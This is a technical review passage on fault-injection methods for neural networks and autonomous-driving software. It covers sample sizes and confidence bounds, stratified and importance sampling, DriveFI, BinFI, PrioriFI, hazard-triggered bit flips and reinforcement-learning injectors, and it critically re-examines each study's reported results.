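Engineers who can't try every fault can estimate what share of faults causes a failure from a sample, as pollsters do with voters. In statistical fault injection, they draw faults at random from the fault space, inject them and count the failures. For years, researchers published such counts without saying how precise they were. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) pointed out this gap in *Statistical Fault Injection* and adapted a formula from sampling theory that gives the number of injections needed for a chosen precision. Researchers now widely use the formula for neural networks.

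### How many faults to inject

The formula is

*n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))*

Here n is the number of faults to inject and N is the number in the fault space. The margin of error is e, so a value of 0.05 means 5 percentage points either way. The value of t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. At 95% confidence, about 95 in 100 campaigns, each with a new random sample, would give an interval that contains the true failure rate.

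The last symbol, p, is the failure rate, which nobody knows before the campaign. Engineers usually set it to 0.5, because that value maximizes p × (1 − p) and therefore n. At 95% confidence, t² × p × (1 − p) is then 0.9604. For a very large fault space, n approaches 0.9604 / e², which is 384.16 for a 5-point margin and 9,604 for a 1-point margin.

| Faults in the fault space | 5-point margin | 1-point margin | 0.1-point margin |
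|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 906 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 4,900 | 9,897 |
| 1 million | 385 | 9,513 | 489,901 |
| 800 million | 385 | 9,604 | 959,249 |

The last row, the classifier with 25 million weights and one flipped bit, has 800 times as many faults as the row above, but a 1-point margin takes only 91 more injections. The typical error of an estimate from n random faults is √(p(1 − p)/n). The size of the fault space, N, affects this error only through a correction factor, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which applies because engineers don't draw the same fault twice. When the sample is a tiny part of the fault space, this factor is almost exactly 1.

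Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) studied two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. Each fault holds one bit of one weight permanently at 0 or 1, so there are about 17 million possible faults in ResNet-20 and 141 million in MobileNetV2. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, the sample-size formula gives 16,625 injections for ResNet-20 and 16,639 for MobileNetV2.

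The number of injections depends mainly on the precision required. Because the margin of error e is squared, making it ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many injections, until the sample approaches the whole fault space.

### Small failure rates

A margin of error of several percentage points is of little use when the failure rate is a fraction of a point. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an estimate of 0.16% with a 5-point margin, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. They therefore aim for margins as small as 0.01 points. With the assumed failure rate p set to 0.5, a 0.01-point margin requires 15.6 million injections for ResNet-20, about nine-tenths of all possible faults.

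The method saves injections by replacing the 0.5 in the formula with the failure rate measured so far. In one run, 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Putting 1.32% into the formula and injecting 206 more faults gave 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, which met the 1-point target. An exhaustive campaign lasting about 37 days measured the true rate as 1.16%. Over ten runs, the method needed 980 injections on average, compared with 16,625 for the cautious calculation using 0.5. A 0.01-point margin still took 5.3 million injections.

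Even the successful estimate is loose for a safety engineer, since 1.28% plus or minus 0.98 points ranges from 0.30% to 2.26%. The method is also unreliable when no failures occur, because it calculates the margin from the observed failure rate. If none of the first 670 faults causes a failure, the observed rate and the margin are both zero, and the campaign stops as if the estimate were exact. Yet a group of faults with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce no failures in 670 injections about half the time.

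Clean results need a different calculation. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n*

After 670 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.45%. After 5,000, it could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean 480,000 harmful faults in a fault space of 800 million. Showing that fewer than one fault in a million causes a failure takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

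The runs also have to be independent. If engineers try 50 faults on 100 images each, they have 5,000 runs but only 50 faults. If all 50 prove harmless, up to 6% of the other faults could still be harmful.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) protect language models by spreading the influence of unusually large activations over many numbers. To test the protection, they ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, flipping each bit of the main 8-bit weights with a probability of 0.03%. A single trial therefore flipped between about 860,000 and 15.7 million bits. They counted a trial as a failure if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100.

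The protected models never failed in 1,000 trials each. Liu and Chen warn that this "should not be interpreted as a zero-risk guarantee", and by the 3/n rule each model's failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. Without protection, three of the four models failed in only 0.1 to 0.2% of trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 trials, so for these three the failure counts alone are weak evidence that the protection helped. For the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the drop from 34 failures to none is far too large to be due to chance.

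The perplexities are better evidence than the count of failures, which depends on the one or two trials that cross the failure threshold. Perplexity is a graded measurement, so every trial contributes to it. In Llama-2-7B, the worst perplexity fell from 934 to 6.4.

### What an average hides

The 1.16% failure rate for ResNet-20 is an average over faults with very different effects. In the exhaustive campaign, faults in the 20 lowest bits of a weight never caused a wrong prediction, while most failures came from bit 30, the top exponent bit. Ruospo's group describe that bit's failure rate as close to 50%, but that can't be quite right. Each of the 32 bit positions has the same number of faults, so even if bit 30 caused every failure, its rate would be about 37% (32 × 1.16%).

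Half of the faults in this population have no effect because they hold one of a weight's bits at the value, 0 or 1, that it already has. Among the faults that change a weight, the failure rate is 2.32%, twice the published average.

A sample large enough for the whole network says little about its parts. Of the 16,625 faults in the ResNet-20 sample, only about 27 fall in the first layer, and 27 injections can leave an estimate off by as much as 25 points at 99% confidence. In their 2023 paper, Ruospo and colleagues criticise researchers who use such samples to pick out the most vulnerable layer or bit. They argue that the formula assumes the same failure probability for every fault, which is plainly untrue across a network. For the overall average this does no harm, as long as the draw is random. Anyone who wants to compare layers or bits has to draw a separate sample from each, and that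 quickly becomes expensive:

| Groups sampled separately in ResNet-20 | Injections | Average margin for a layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole network) | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |
| The same, with p predicted from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 points |

The last row shows their data-aware method. For each bit position, they calculate how far a flip moves a typical weight and convert this distance into a predicted p between 0 and 0.5. Bits whose flips hardly change a weight get a p near zero and therefore very few injections. The exhaustive results for both networks supported the prediction. But if flipping a bit did harm despite hardly changing the weight, that bit would get almost no injections, and the campaign would be unlikely to reveal that the prediction was wrong.

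*A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023), from the same research group, tests U-Net, a network that divides images into regions. It reports that a badly designed statistical campaign missed some of the network's critical parts, while a properly divided sample of 0.07% of the faults measured every layer and bit position to within a percentage point.

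Even a divided sample will probably miss a single dangerous bit. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model answer almost at random by flipping one carefully chosen bit. The altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a check for out-of-range values would not catch it. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits. If only one of them had this effect, a million random injections would have a 1 in 128,000 chance of hitting it. One such bit hardly changes the risk from accidental faults, but if someone may attack the system, it could matter more than the average effect of a fault.

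Random trials sometimes lead to critical bits if each trial flips many bits at once. Liu and Chen ran 500 such trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, and perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of them. For some of the worst trials, they narrowed down the flipped bits and tested the remaining candidates one at a time until they found single flips that ruined the model. The weights they traced were all multiplied by the same activation, which reached about 6, while neighbouring activations mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

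### Dividing the faults by value

Stratified sampling makes better use of a fixed number of injections. Engineers divide the faults into groups, called strata, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size.

Suppose flipping a certain bit causes a failure half the time in 10% of a layer's values and never in the other 90%. The overall failure rate is 5%. With 1,000 injections spread at random, the 95% margin of error is about 1.35 percentage points. If engineers instead put 900 injections in the vulnerable 10% and 100 in the rest, the usual calculation gives a margin of 0.33 points.

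The narrow margin is justified only if the engineers have some reason beyond the 100 clean runs to believe that the first group is harmless. Those runs alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in that group, which could add 2.7 points to the overall rate.

For TreeFI, which groups values into intervals, Bires and colleagues find that reason in the size of the change a flip makes. The method first records how often each value occurs when the network runs without faults. A regression tree, which repeatedly splits a range where the averages on either side differ most, then sets the boundaries for each layer and bit. Every interval k gets a risk score r_k between 0 and 1. In the main setting, the score is 0.5 when a flip typically changes the number by ten times the largest normal value in the layer. It approaches 1 for bigger changes and 0 for smaller ones. If W_k is the share of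 values that fall in the interval, the number of injections there is proportional to

*W_k × √(r_k × (1 − r_k))*

and the estimated failure rate for the layer and bit is

*p = sum over all k of (W_k × p_k)*

where p_k is the share of injections in interval k that changed the predicted label. Most injections go to common intervals with scores near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess. Intervals where a flip makes a number astronomically large get few, because failure seems almost certain. That guess can be wrong, since an enormous negative number just before a ReLU turns into a harmless zero.

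Bires and colleagues compared the number of injections with what the data-aware method needs for the same target, a 1-point margin at 99% confidence for each layer and bit. A multiplier decides how large a change has to be to score 0.5. The table gives their figures for activation faults with the multiplier at 1 and at 10:

| Network | Data-aware method | TreeFI, multiplier 1 | TreeFI, multiplier 10 | Reduction |
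|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 740,354 | 100,046 | 34,934 | 7.4 to 21.2 times |
| RepVGG-A0 | 1,812,919 | 308,303 | 103,552 | 5.9 to 17.5 times |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1,664,695 | 137,091 | 34,816 | 12.1 to 47.8 times |
| DeiT-Small | 1,749,489 | 113,820 | 24,254 | 15.4 to 72.1 times |
| DeiT-Base | 1,781,928 | 121,702 | 26,970 | 14.6 to 66.1 times |

With the multiplier at 10, the average reduction is 44.9-fold. On ResNet8, the campaign took 28 minutes, compared with over 7 hours for the data-aware method and nearly 10 hours for the iterative one. The reduction is smaller for weights, whose values vary less, and averaged 11.2-fold over three networks.

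It is harder to judge whether TreeFI's estimates are as good as those of the two older methods. The best evidence is the exhaustive test on ResNet8, where TreeFI's average errors were smaller than theirs, especially in the first three layers and at bit 30, though all three methods had average errors below 1 point. Changing the multiplier from 1 to 10 altered the average error by less than 0.05 points. But a 1-point target is not very demanding for most bits, since an estimate of zero would meet it without any injections wherever flips almost never cause a failure.

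The settings matter too. Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations on ResNet8, varying the multiplier and how steeply the risk score rises from 0 to 1, and 28 missed the 1-point target. The gentler curves all met it, while the steepest mostly failed because they left too few injections for intervals with low risk scores. The researchers could tell which settings failed only because they already had the right answers for ResNet8.

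Bires and colleagues had no exhaustive results for the larger networks, so the 72.1-fold reduction for DeiT-Small only compares two required sample sizes. On DeiT-Tiny, the data-aware method took 111 hours to cover three layers, and its failure rates there followed the same pattern as TreeFI's but differed somewhat in size. The two sets matched once the data-aware results were weighted by interval. This is a little puzzling, because a random sample should already contain each interval in about the right proportion. For weights, TreeFI's estimates differed from those of the older sampling methods by no more than 0.044 points on average, but close agreement between estimates doesn't show that either set is accurate.

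### Sampling the faults that look dangerous

TreeFI is designed to estimate an average accurately, while *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses a related technique, importance sampling, to find harmful faults quickly. It uses the same kind of gradients as training to calculate how strongly the network's output depends on each weight or activation, and then on each of that value's 32 bits. The stronger the dependence, the more likely the method is to pick a fault in that bit.

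When gradients guided the choice of faults, precision, the share of injected faults that lower the network's accuracy by at least a set amount, reached 59.4% within the first 100 faults. Precision was up to 15 times that of random sampling, but the advantage varied between networks. On VGG11, an older image classifier, simply favouring the higher bits worked better than using gradients.

The method picks faults that are likely to be harmful, so its precision of 59.4% is not the share of all faults that are harmful. Engineers could correct for this by giving less weight to the faults the method favours, but Colucci and colleagues don't calculate a failure rate. They also credit the method with finding 100% of critical faults. This is true only in the sense that a long enough campaign would eventually try every fault, as random sampling would too.

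The faults that Colucci and colleagues' method selects are useful for strengthening a network. The researchers trained a small clothing classifier while injecting five of these faults. Its accuracy under those faults was 90.1%, compared with 83.2% for a normally trained version. Training with five random faults instead left accuracy under the selected faults at 83.1%.

### The population behind the percentage

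The confidence level applies only to the population of faults that engineers sample from, however they draw the sample. Bires and colleagues write that they don't assess how realistic their fault model is, and use single flips in software because these give a fully known population to test the method on. A 1-point margin accounts for random variation between samples, but not for the difference between software faults and circuit faults, which changed the average failure rate more than fivefold in the experiments by Tonetto and colleagues.

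The population also includes the moments at which faults can occur. When Huang and colleagues injected activation faults at a random step while language models were writing code, average accuracy fell only from 42.43% to 41.99%. They allowed up to 512 tokens per answer, and note that some faults may have occurred at positions that no longer mattered because the answer was much shorter. Adding harmless moments to the fault space lowers the failure rate without making the model more robust.

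The choice of inputs can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues tested three models on XCOPA, a set of two-choice questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole. Without faults, the models averaged only 55.72%. Huang and colleagues conclude that such tests are of little use for measuring resilience, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

Drawing faults uniformly also means assuming they are all equally likely in practice. Suppose bit 30 causes nearly all the failures in ResNet-20, but real defects affect it only a tenth as often as any other bit. The failure rate in practice would then be about 0.12%. Engineers who injected 5 million uniformly chosen faults would still report 1.16%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

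## Can knowledge of the system point to the critical faults?

Engineers who want to strengthen a system need to know which faults harm it, and random sampling finds few of them if they are rare. Knowledge of the system can narrow the search. Engineers may know how far a car travels while braking, which weights most affect a network's output, or when a command becomes dangerous.

### DriveFI and the safety margin of a car

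Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the physics of braking to choose faults for self-driving software. Their tool, DriveFI, calculates a safety potential for every moment of a drive:

*δ = d_safe − d_stop*

Here d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration, and d_safe is how far it can travel without hitting anything. DriveFI calculates both distances forwards and sideways and treats the edges of the lane as objects. The car is safe while δ is positive in both directions. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

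For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 41 metres away, δ is 1 metre. A throttle fault that raises the speed to 20.3 metres per second would do no harm on an empty road, but here it lengthens the stopping distance to 41.2 metres, so δ becomes negative.

Simulating one fault took about nine minutes, so DriveFI first predicts the effect with a Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The arrows follow the design of the driving software, from perception through planning to the throttle, brake and steering, and from there to the car's motion. The search has five steps:

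1. Simulate the drive once without a fault and record the variables in every scene, meaning every camera frame.
2. For each scene and each possible fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value and remove the arrows that lead into it. If the fault sets the throttle, for instance, the planner no longer determines the throttle, but the throttle still affects the speed.
3. Calculate the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one scene later, and from these the new stopping distance.
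4. Keep the fault if δ falls to zero or below.
5. Inject the faults that remain into the simulator, one at a time.

The method is an alternative to random injection but also uses it. The researchers trained the network on fault-free runs and on runs with random faults, because some variables never take unusual values in normal driving.

The DriveFI experiments covered 41 types of fault, each of which sets one output of a software module to a fixed wrong value for a single scene, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. A drive of 2,400 scenes allows 98,400 such faults, and simulating them all would take 615 days. DriveFI searched three drives totalling 7,200 scenes and picked out 561 faults in less than four hours. In the simulator, 460 of these caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. The hazards were concentrated in 68 scenes.

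In one drive, DriveFI found no critical faults because all the other vehicles were in another lane. In another drive, the critical moments came when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. A third drive also had critical moments on bends, where the car could lose the lane markings and had no vehicle ahead to follow.

Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives, and the four hours leave out the roughly 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. Correcting both gives a speed-up of about 760 times, not counting the runs used for training.

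### Was the random baseline a fair comparison?

None of the 5,000 random injections that Jha and colleagues ran over several weeks caused a hazard. However, many of these runs used a different kind of fault and different driving software:

| | Random bit flips | Random module faults | DriveFI's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | DriveAV (Nvidia) | DriveAV and Apollo (Baidu) | Apollo |
| Roads | Motorways | Motorways and city streets | City streets |
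| Fault | Flipped bits in the result of a GPU instruction | Wrong output from a software module | Wrong output from a software module |
| Runs | 2,400 | Apparently the rest of the 5,000 | 561 |
| Hazards | 0 | 0 | 460 |

A flipped bit in the GPU must pass through several stages of software before it can affect the car, and only 1.9% of the flips changed a driving command. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software, which the researchers expect a backup system to handle. DriveFI's selected faults skip the first of these stages because they start at a module's output. They caused 460 hazards in 561 runs, while the bit flips caused none in 5,000. That difference reflects both how the faults were chosen and how late in the software they were injected.

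Random single faults in module outputs are a better comparison. They caused no hazards either, which is not very surprising. If the 460 confirmed hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 possible faults in the three drives, a random injection would hit one only about once in 640 runs. The faults DriveFI chose caused hazards in 82% of runs, about 500 times as often. DriveFI's advantage is smaller if its search missed other hazardous faults.

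Jha and colleagues give three reasons why the software masked most random faults. It recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error often disappears before it reaches the throttle or brake. It also combines several sensors and smooths its commands, which dampens a single wrong value. And in most scenes the car has enough room to recover. When the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 scenes in a row, DriveAV sped up and then braked to compensate. Apollo failed to recover from a similar fault that began too late for the car to stop. Hazards from such long faults show that the clean random baseline depends on faults being short.

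### BinFI's binary search

In *BinFI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for the critical bits in a neural network, which are those that change its result when flipped. They assumed that a larger error in a number does at least as much harm as a smaller one. If so, a binary search can find the boundary in each number above which every flip is critical and below which every flip is harmless.

BinFI takes the bits of a number that are 0 and flips the middle one. If the result changes, it counts all the higher bits in the group as critical too and continues in the lower half. If the result stays the same, it counts all the lower bits as harmless and continues in the upper half. It then repeats the search for the bits that are 1, since flipping those changes the number in the opposite direction. The full search takes about six injections for a 32-bit number. For AlexNet, an image classifier,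 BinFI needed 217,562 injections, compared with 1,111,970 for an exhaustive campaign.

Chen and colleagues checked BinFI against exhaustive fault injection on selected parts of networks for steering and for recognising traffic signs and vehicles. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits on average, and 99.63% of the bits it labelled critical were critical. Random injection with the same number of runs found about 19% of the critical bits, roughly the share of all bits it tried.

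Between 9% and 53% of all bits were critical, depending on the network and on how large a steering error counted as a failure. Chen and colleagues used a fixed-point format with 21 bits for the whole-number part, so many flips produced very large values. BinFI accurately located the boundary between critical and non-critical bits with a fifth of the computation, which is a different task from finding a few hundred dangerous faults among hundreds of thousands. Chen and colleagues also tested only ten inputs per network. They acknowledge that random sampling estimates the overall failure rate nearly as accurately with far fewer runs.

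The assumption about larger errors can fail when an error reaches the output by two routes that partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an error of size x at the fault changes the output by

*E(x) = 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)*

An error of 2 changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0, so BinFI would count all smaller errors as harmless. But an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5, which could be enough to change the result. The researchers argue that such exceptions mostly involve small errors that are unlikely to matter.

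Normalisation causes a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet that rescales each value according to its neighbours, so a larger error can produce a smaller output. BinFI still found 98.8% of the critical bits, but nearly a quarter of the bits it labelled critical were harmless. The batch normalisation in many image classifiers doesn't have this effect, because it applies a fixed scale after training. Transformers rescale activations according to their current values, so BinFI's accuracy on image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

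### Ranking bits by sensitivity

A network's derivatives can also indicate which faults may be critical. Colucci and colleagues use gradients for importance sampling. *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the loss and measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change.

PrioriFI ranks the weights by this measure. Its initial order is to flip the top bit of every weight, following that ranking, then the second bit of every weight, and so on. Higher bits are often no more sensitive than lower ones, partly because ReLUs mask some large errors, so PrioriFI revises the order during the campaign, using the damage from earlier flips to predict which bits to try next.

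In PrioriFI, Weng and colleagues score how consistently higher bits do more harm, from +1 if they always do to −1 if they never do. Their three networks scored only between 0.25 and 0.40. This doesn't directly contradict BinFI's high accuracy, because BinFI compares bits within one activation and checks only whether the result changes. PrioriFI measures how much damage faults in weights do, and part of its criticism concerns comparisons between different weights.

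The table shows how much faster each ranking found half of the sensitive bits than random injection did. ECON-T is a network for compressing data at the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation is intense.

| Network | Consistency score | Hessian alone | PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T | 0.32 | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel | 0.25 | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.40 | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

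Learning from earlier injections helped on the first two networks but not on the third, the network where higher bits most consistently did more harm than lower ones. The final version of this work appeared at ASPLOS, a computer architecture conference. KRG's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS’26* (2026), a page by the researchers' laboratory, repeats the warning against assuming that higher bits do more harm.

### Hazard analysis and the timing of a fault

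Sensitivity measures can help engineers decide where to inject a fault, but not when. To choose the timing, they can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which safety experts map how a system is controlled and work out when each command would be dangerous. For instance, accelerating is dangerous when a car is close to a slower vehicle. According to Morozov and colleagues, STPA requires a lot of expertise in system theory and control engineering.

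Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, turned such statements into rules that trigger a fault. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose neural network predicts the car's path from camera, radar and GPS data. One of their rules covers acceleration:

*distance to the car ahead / own speed ≤ 2.5 seconds, and own speed > speed of the car ahead*

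When both conditions hold, the injector flips two bits in the network's weights that make the car accelerate. Similar rules trigger steering faults when a fast-moving car is near the edge of its lane.

To choose the bits, the researchers score each weight w by (g × w)², where g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path. They take the 100 highest-scoring weights and test flips of candidate bits in them, one at a time, on recorded driving data. They keep the flip that shifts the predicted path furthest in the intended direction, such as forwards or to the left, and then search for the next one.

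Each row of faults in the table covers 400 simulated drives of one minute:

| Bits flipped | Time of the fault | Too close to the car ahead | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random | Chosen by the rules | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random bits in the 20 top-scoring weights | Random | 3% | 1% |
| Random bits in the 20 top-scoring weights | Chosen by the rules | 1.5% | 1% |
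| Found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Found by the search | Chosen by the rules | 42.25% | 76% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the full method finds 29.56 times as many hazards as the strongest baseline. They get this figure by adding the two hazard percentages and dividing by the same sum for random bits in the top 20 weights. The ratio is only 1.19 when the baseline instead injects faults into the same searched bits at random times. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from choosing the bits, and the timing rules did not help when the bits were poorly chosen.

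The rules may be more useful than this comparison suggests, because the "random" times were already restricted to a 20-second period in which the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. The advantage of the bit search, however, may be overstated, because the baselines flipped only sign bits, while the search could also choose the more harmful exponent bits. A baseline that flipped exponent bits at random would show how much the search itself contributes.

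Hazard analysis can also make a search too narrow. An earlier injector by Rubaiyat and colleagues used hazard analysis to discard most of the fault space, and Chen and colleagues criticise it for covering less than 36% of errors. The EAST tests of two-armed robots have a similar limit because they start from hazards reported in earlier papers.

### Invariants from model checking

A model checker can produce the rules that human experts write in STPA, if engineers have a finite-state model of the system. The engineers add faults to the model as events that may occur, and state an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. For two robot arms that pass a block between them, the invariant could be "while the block is in the air, at least one gripper is holding it". If a gripper can break this condition by releasing the block too early, the checker returns a sequence of steps that leads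 to the violation. Testers can then inject the same fault at the same step into the real software or a detailed simulator.

Such combinations are called formal fault injection, as in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023). The two methods partly compensate for each other, because the checker finds rare sequences that a random campaign would probably miss, and the injection run shows whether the real system behaves as the model predicts. The approach suits the control logic around a neural network better than the network itself, which is hard to reduce to a small finite-state model.

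### Faults the model rules out

All of these methods need a model of the system, although one attraction of fault injection was that it didn't need one. DriveFI uses a Bayesian network with equations of motion, BinFI uses an assumption about larger errors, and STPA uses a map of who controls what. If the model wrongly flags a harmless fault, the injection run exposes the mistake, as happened with 101 of DriveFI's 561 selections. But the mistake stays hidden if the model dismisses a dangerous fault, because nobody injects that fault.

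Several simplifications in DriveFI's model could hide faults this way. The model treats the relations between variables as linear and constant over time, and its equations leave out skidding and slopes. It also predicts only one scene ahead, about an eighth of a second at the rate used in the study, so a fault whose effect builds up over several seconds could appear harmless.

DriveFI never selected 56% of the fault types, including any wrong object class from the camera. The driving software may be immune to that fault because it combines the camera with a laser scanner, or the Bayesian network may represent that fault's effect badly. DriveFI would select the same faults in either case. Jha and colleagues write that DriveFI found all critical faults, but they can't know how many it missed without simulating the rejected ones.

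Checking a random sample of the faults that DriveFI rejected would help, but 3,000 runs at nine minutes each would take almost 19 days. Even if none caused a hazard, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or about 295 dangerous faults among the 294,639 rejected. BinFI's developers could measure what their method missed only because they had tried every bit in the parts they tested.

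Colucci and colleagues object to methods that remove faults from the search. Their importance sampling gives every fault some chance of being injected, and users can reserve a share of the injections for faults drawn uniformly at random. If these random injections reveal dangerous faults that were ranked as harmless, engineers know that the model guiding the search needs correcting.

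## Can reinforcement learning guide the injections?

The methods used to guide injection so far start from what engineers already know, such as the layout that Jha and colleagues built into DriveFI's Bayesian network. With reinforcement learning, a program can learn some of this from the injection runs. It tries a fault, gets a score for how much danger the fault caused, and adjusts its next choice. In 2024, Yu and colleagues wrote that choosing the location, type and intensity of faults still relied mainly on experts, and they expected learning algorithms to take over part of that work.

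In their review, Morozov and colleagues call for "intelligent fault injection" and describe combining fault injection with reinforcement learning as promising. Andrey Morozov, who led the review, also co-wrote an early demonstration of the approach, the 2020 cruise-control study by Moradi and colleagues. The recommendation may still be right, but it isn't independent of that earlier work.

### The injector as a learning agent

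In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that makes decisions, interacts with an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called a reward. Over many runs, called episodes, it adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total

*r_0 + γ × r_1 + γ² × r_2 + …*

where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

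In guided fault injection, the injector is the agent, and the environment is the system under test and its surroundings, such as a car and the traffic around it. Each action sets the fault's parameters, and the reward rises as the system comes closer to violating a safety requirement. If two cars must stay at least 30 metres apart, the reward could be 30 minus the actual distance. A fault that leaves 50 metres between them then gives a reward of −20, one that leaves 31 metres gives −1, and one that leaves 25 metres gives 5.

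The agent needs this graded score because most faults do no harm. If it received only "safe" or "unsafe", it would have nothing to learn from until it happened to cause a violation. Distances show which of two harmless faults came closer to causing a violation.

### A stuck speed sensor

Moradi and colleagues set up their cruise-control experiment this way:

| Part | In the cruise-control experiment |
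|---|---|
| Agent | The injector that replaces the velocity signal |
| Environment | The simulated car, its controller and the traffic |
| Observations | The car's acceleration and its distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Actions | The value at which the sensor sticks and the time when it sticks |
| Episode | One simulated drive |

The reward at each moment was

*R = (10 / x)² + 0.1 × v − t*

where x is the distance to the vehicle ahead (counted as 200 if it is larger), v is the car's speed and t is the time since the start. In metres and metres per second, the distance term is 0.04 at 50 metres, 1 at 10 metres and 25 at 2 metres. The speed term is 3 for a car at 30 metres per second, so the agent earns more from speed than from closeness until the gap is below about 6 metres. The researchers wanted the speed term to draw the search towards the start of a dangerous situation and the distance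 term to take over near the end. When they left out speed, the agent found fewer critical faults. They included the time term to encourage early faults, but it can affect the agent's choices only if a drive can end early, since otherwise every drive loses the same amount.

Moradi and colleagues used a learning algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) because fault values and injection times are continuous, so a method that lists every possible action would not work. DDPG trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor turns observations into a fault value and an injection time, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted reward.

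Because the location was fixed, they would have had to move the injector and train again to test the radar.

For comparison, they ran Monte Carlo injection, which drew the value and time at random, twice:

| | Random injection (mean of two campaigns) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations until the first critical fault | 15 | 3 |
| Critical faults in 100 simulations | 3 | 19 |

The first row is weak evidence. If 3% of random faults are critical, random injection would also find one within three simulations about 9% of the time, and an agent is unlikely to have learned much from two drives. The difference between 19 and 3 is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers counted an episode as unsafe if it earned more reward than the fault-free drive, and a car can also earn more merely by going faster. They took the most frequent fault value and time from one high-scoring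 episode, replayed that fault, and confirmed that the car came too close to the vehicle ahead.

Their comparison also leaves out the time they spent designing the reward and the networks, partly by trial and error. They explain that this time depends heavily on the user's expertise. An engineer who spends a day adjusting a reward could have run many random simulations instead.

This problem also may not have needed reinforcement learning. A stuck sensor has one value and one starting time, so an ordinary optimiser could try a pair, record the smallest gap between the cars and use the result to choose the next pair. Moradi and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Learning a policy has a clearer advantage when the fault can change during a run and the best next step depends on what the car is doing.

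### Faults that change during a drive

In *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023) studied faults of this kind. Their agents could change the fault at every step of the simulation. They tested two models in the simulation program Simulink: a cruise controller that received false velocity values, and an automatic emergency brake with noise added to a signal. For each system, they tried five learning algorithms and three rewards, with both default settings and settings tuned by an automatic search.

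Two of the rewards came from the safety specification. One was the required distance minus the actual distance. The other used signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on signals over time, such as "from 0 to 30 seconds, the distance is always at least the safe distance". The software turned this statement into a robustness value, the smallest margin during those 30 seconds, and reversed its sign to get the reward. A drive whose smallest margin was 4 metres therefore got a reward of −4. For the third reward, an engineer chose a weighted mix of signals, which for the cruise controller were distance, speed and time.

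The researchers gave random injection the same computing time as the agents. The table shows how many faults that violated the specification each method found:

| Method | Cruise control | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, default settings | 10 | 1 |
| Random, about 70,000 simulations | 0 | 0 |
| Learning, tuned settings | 10 | 6 |
| Random, about 450,000 simulations | 1 | 3 |

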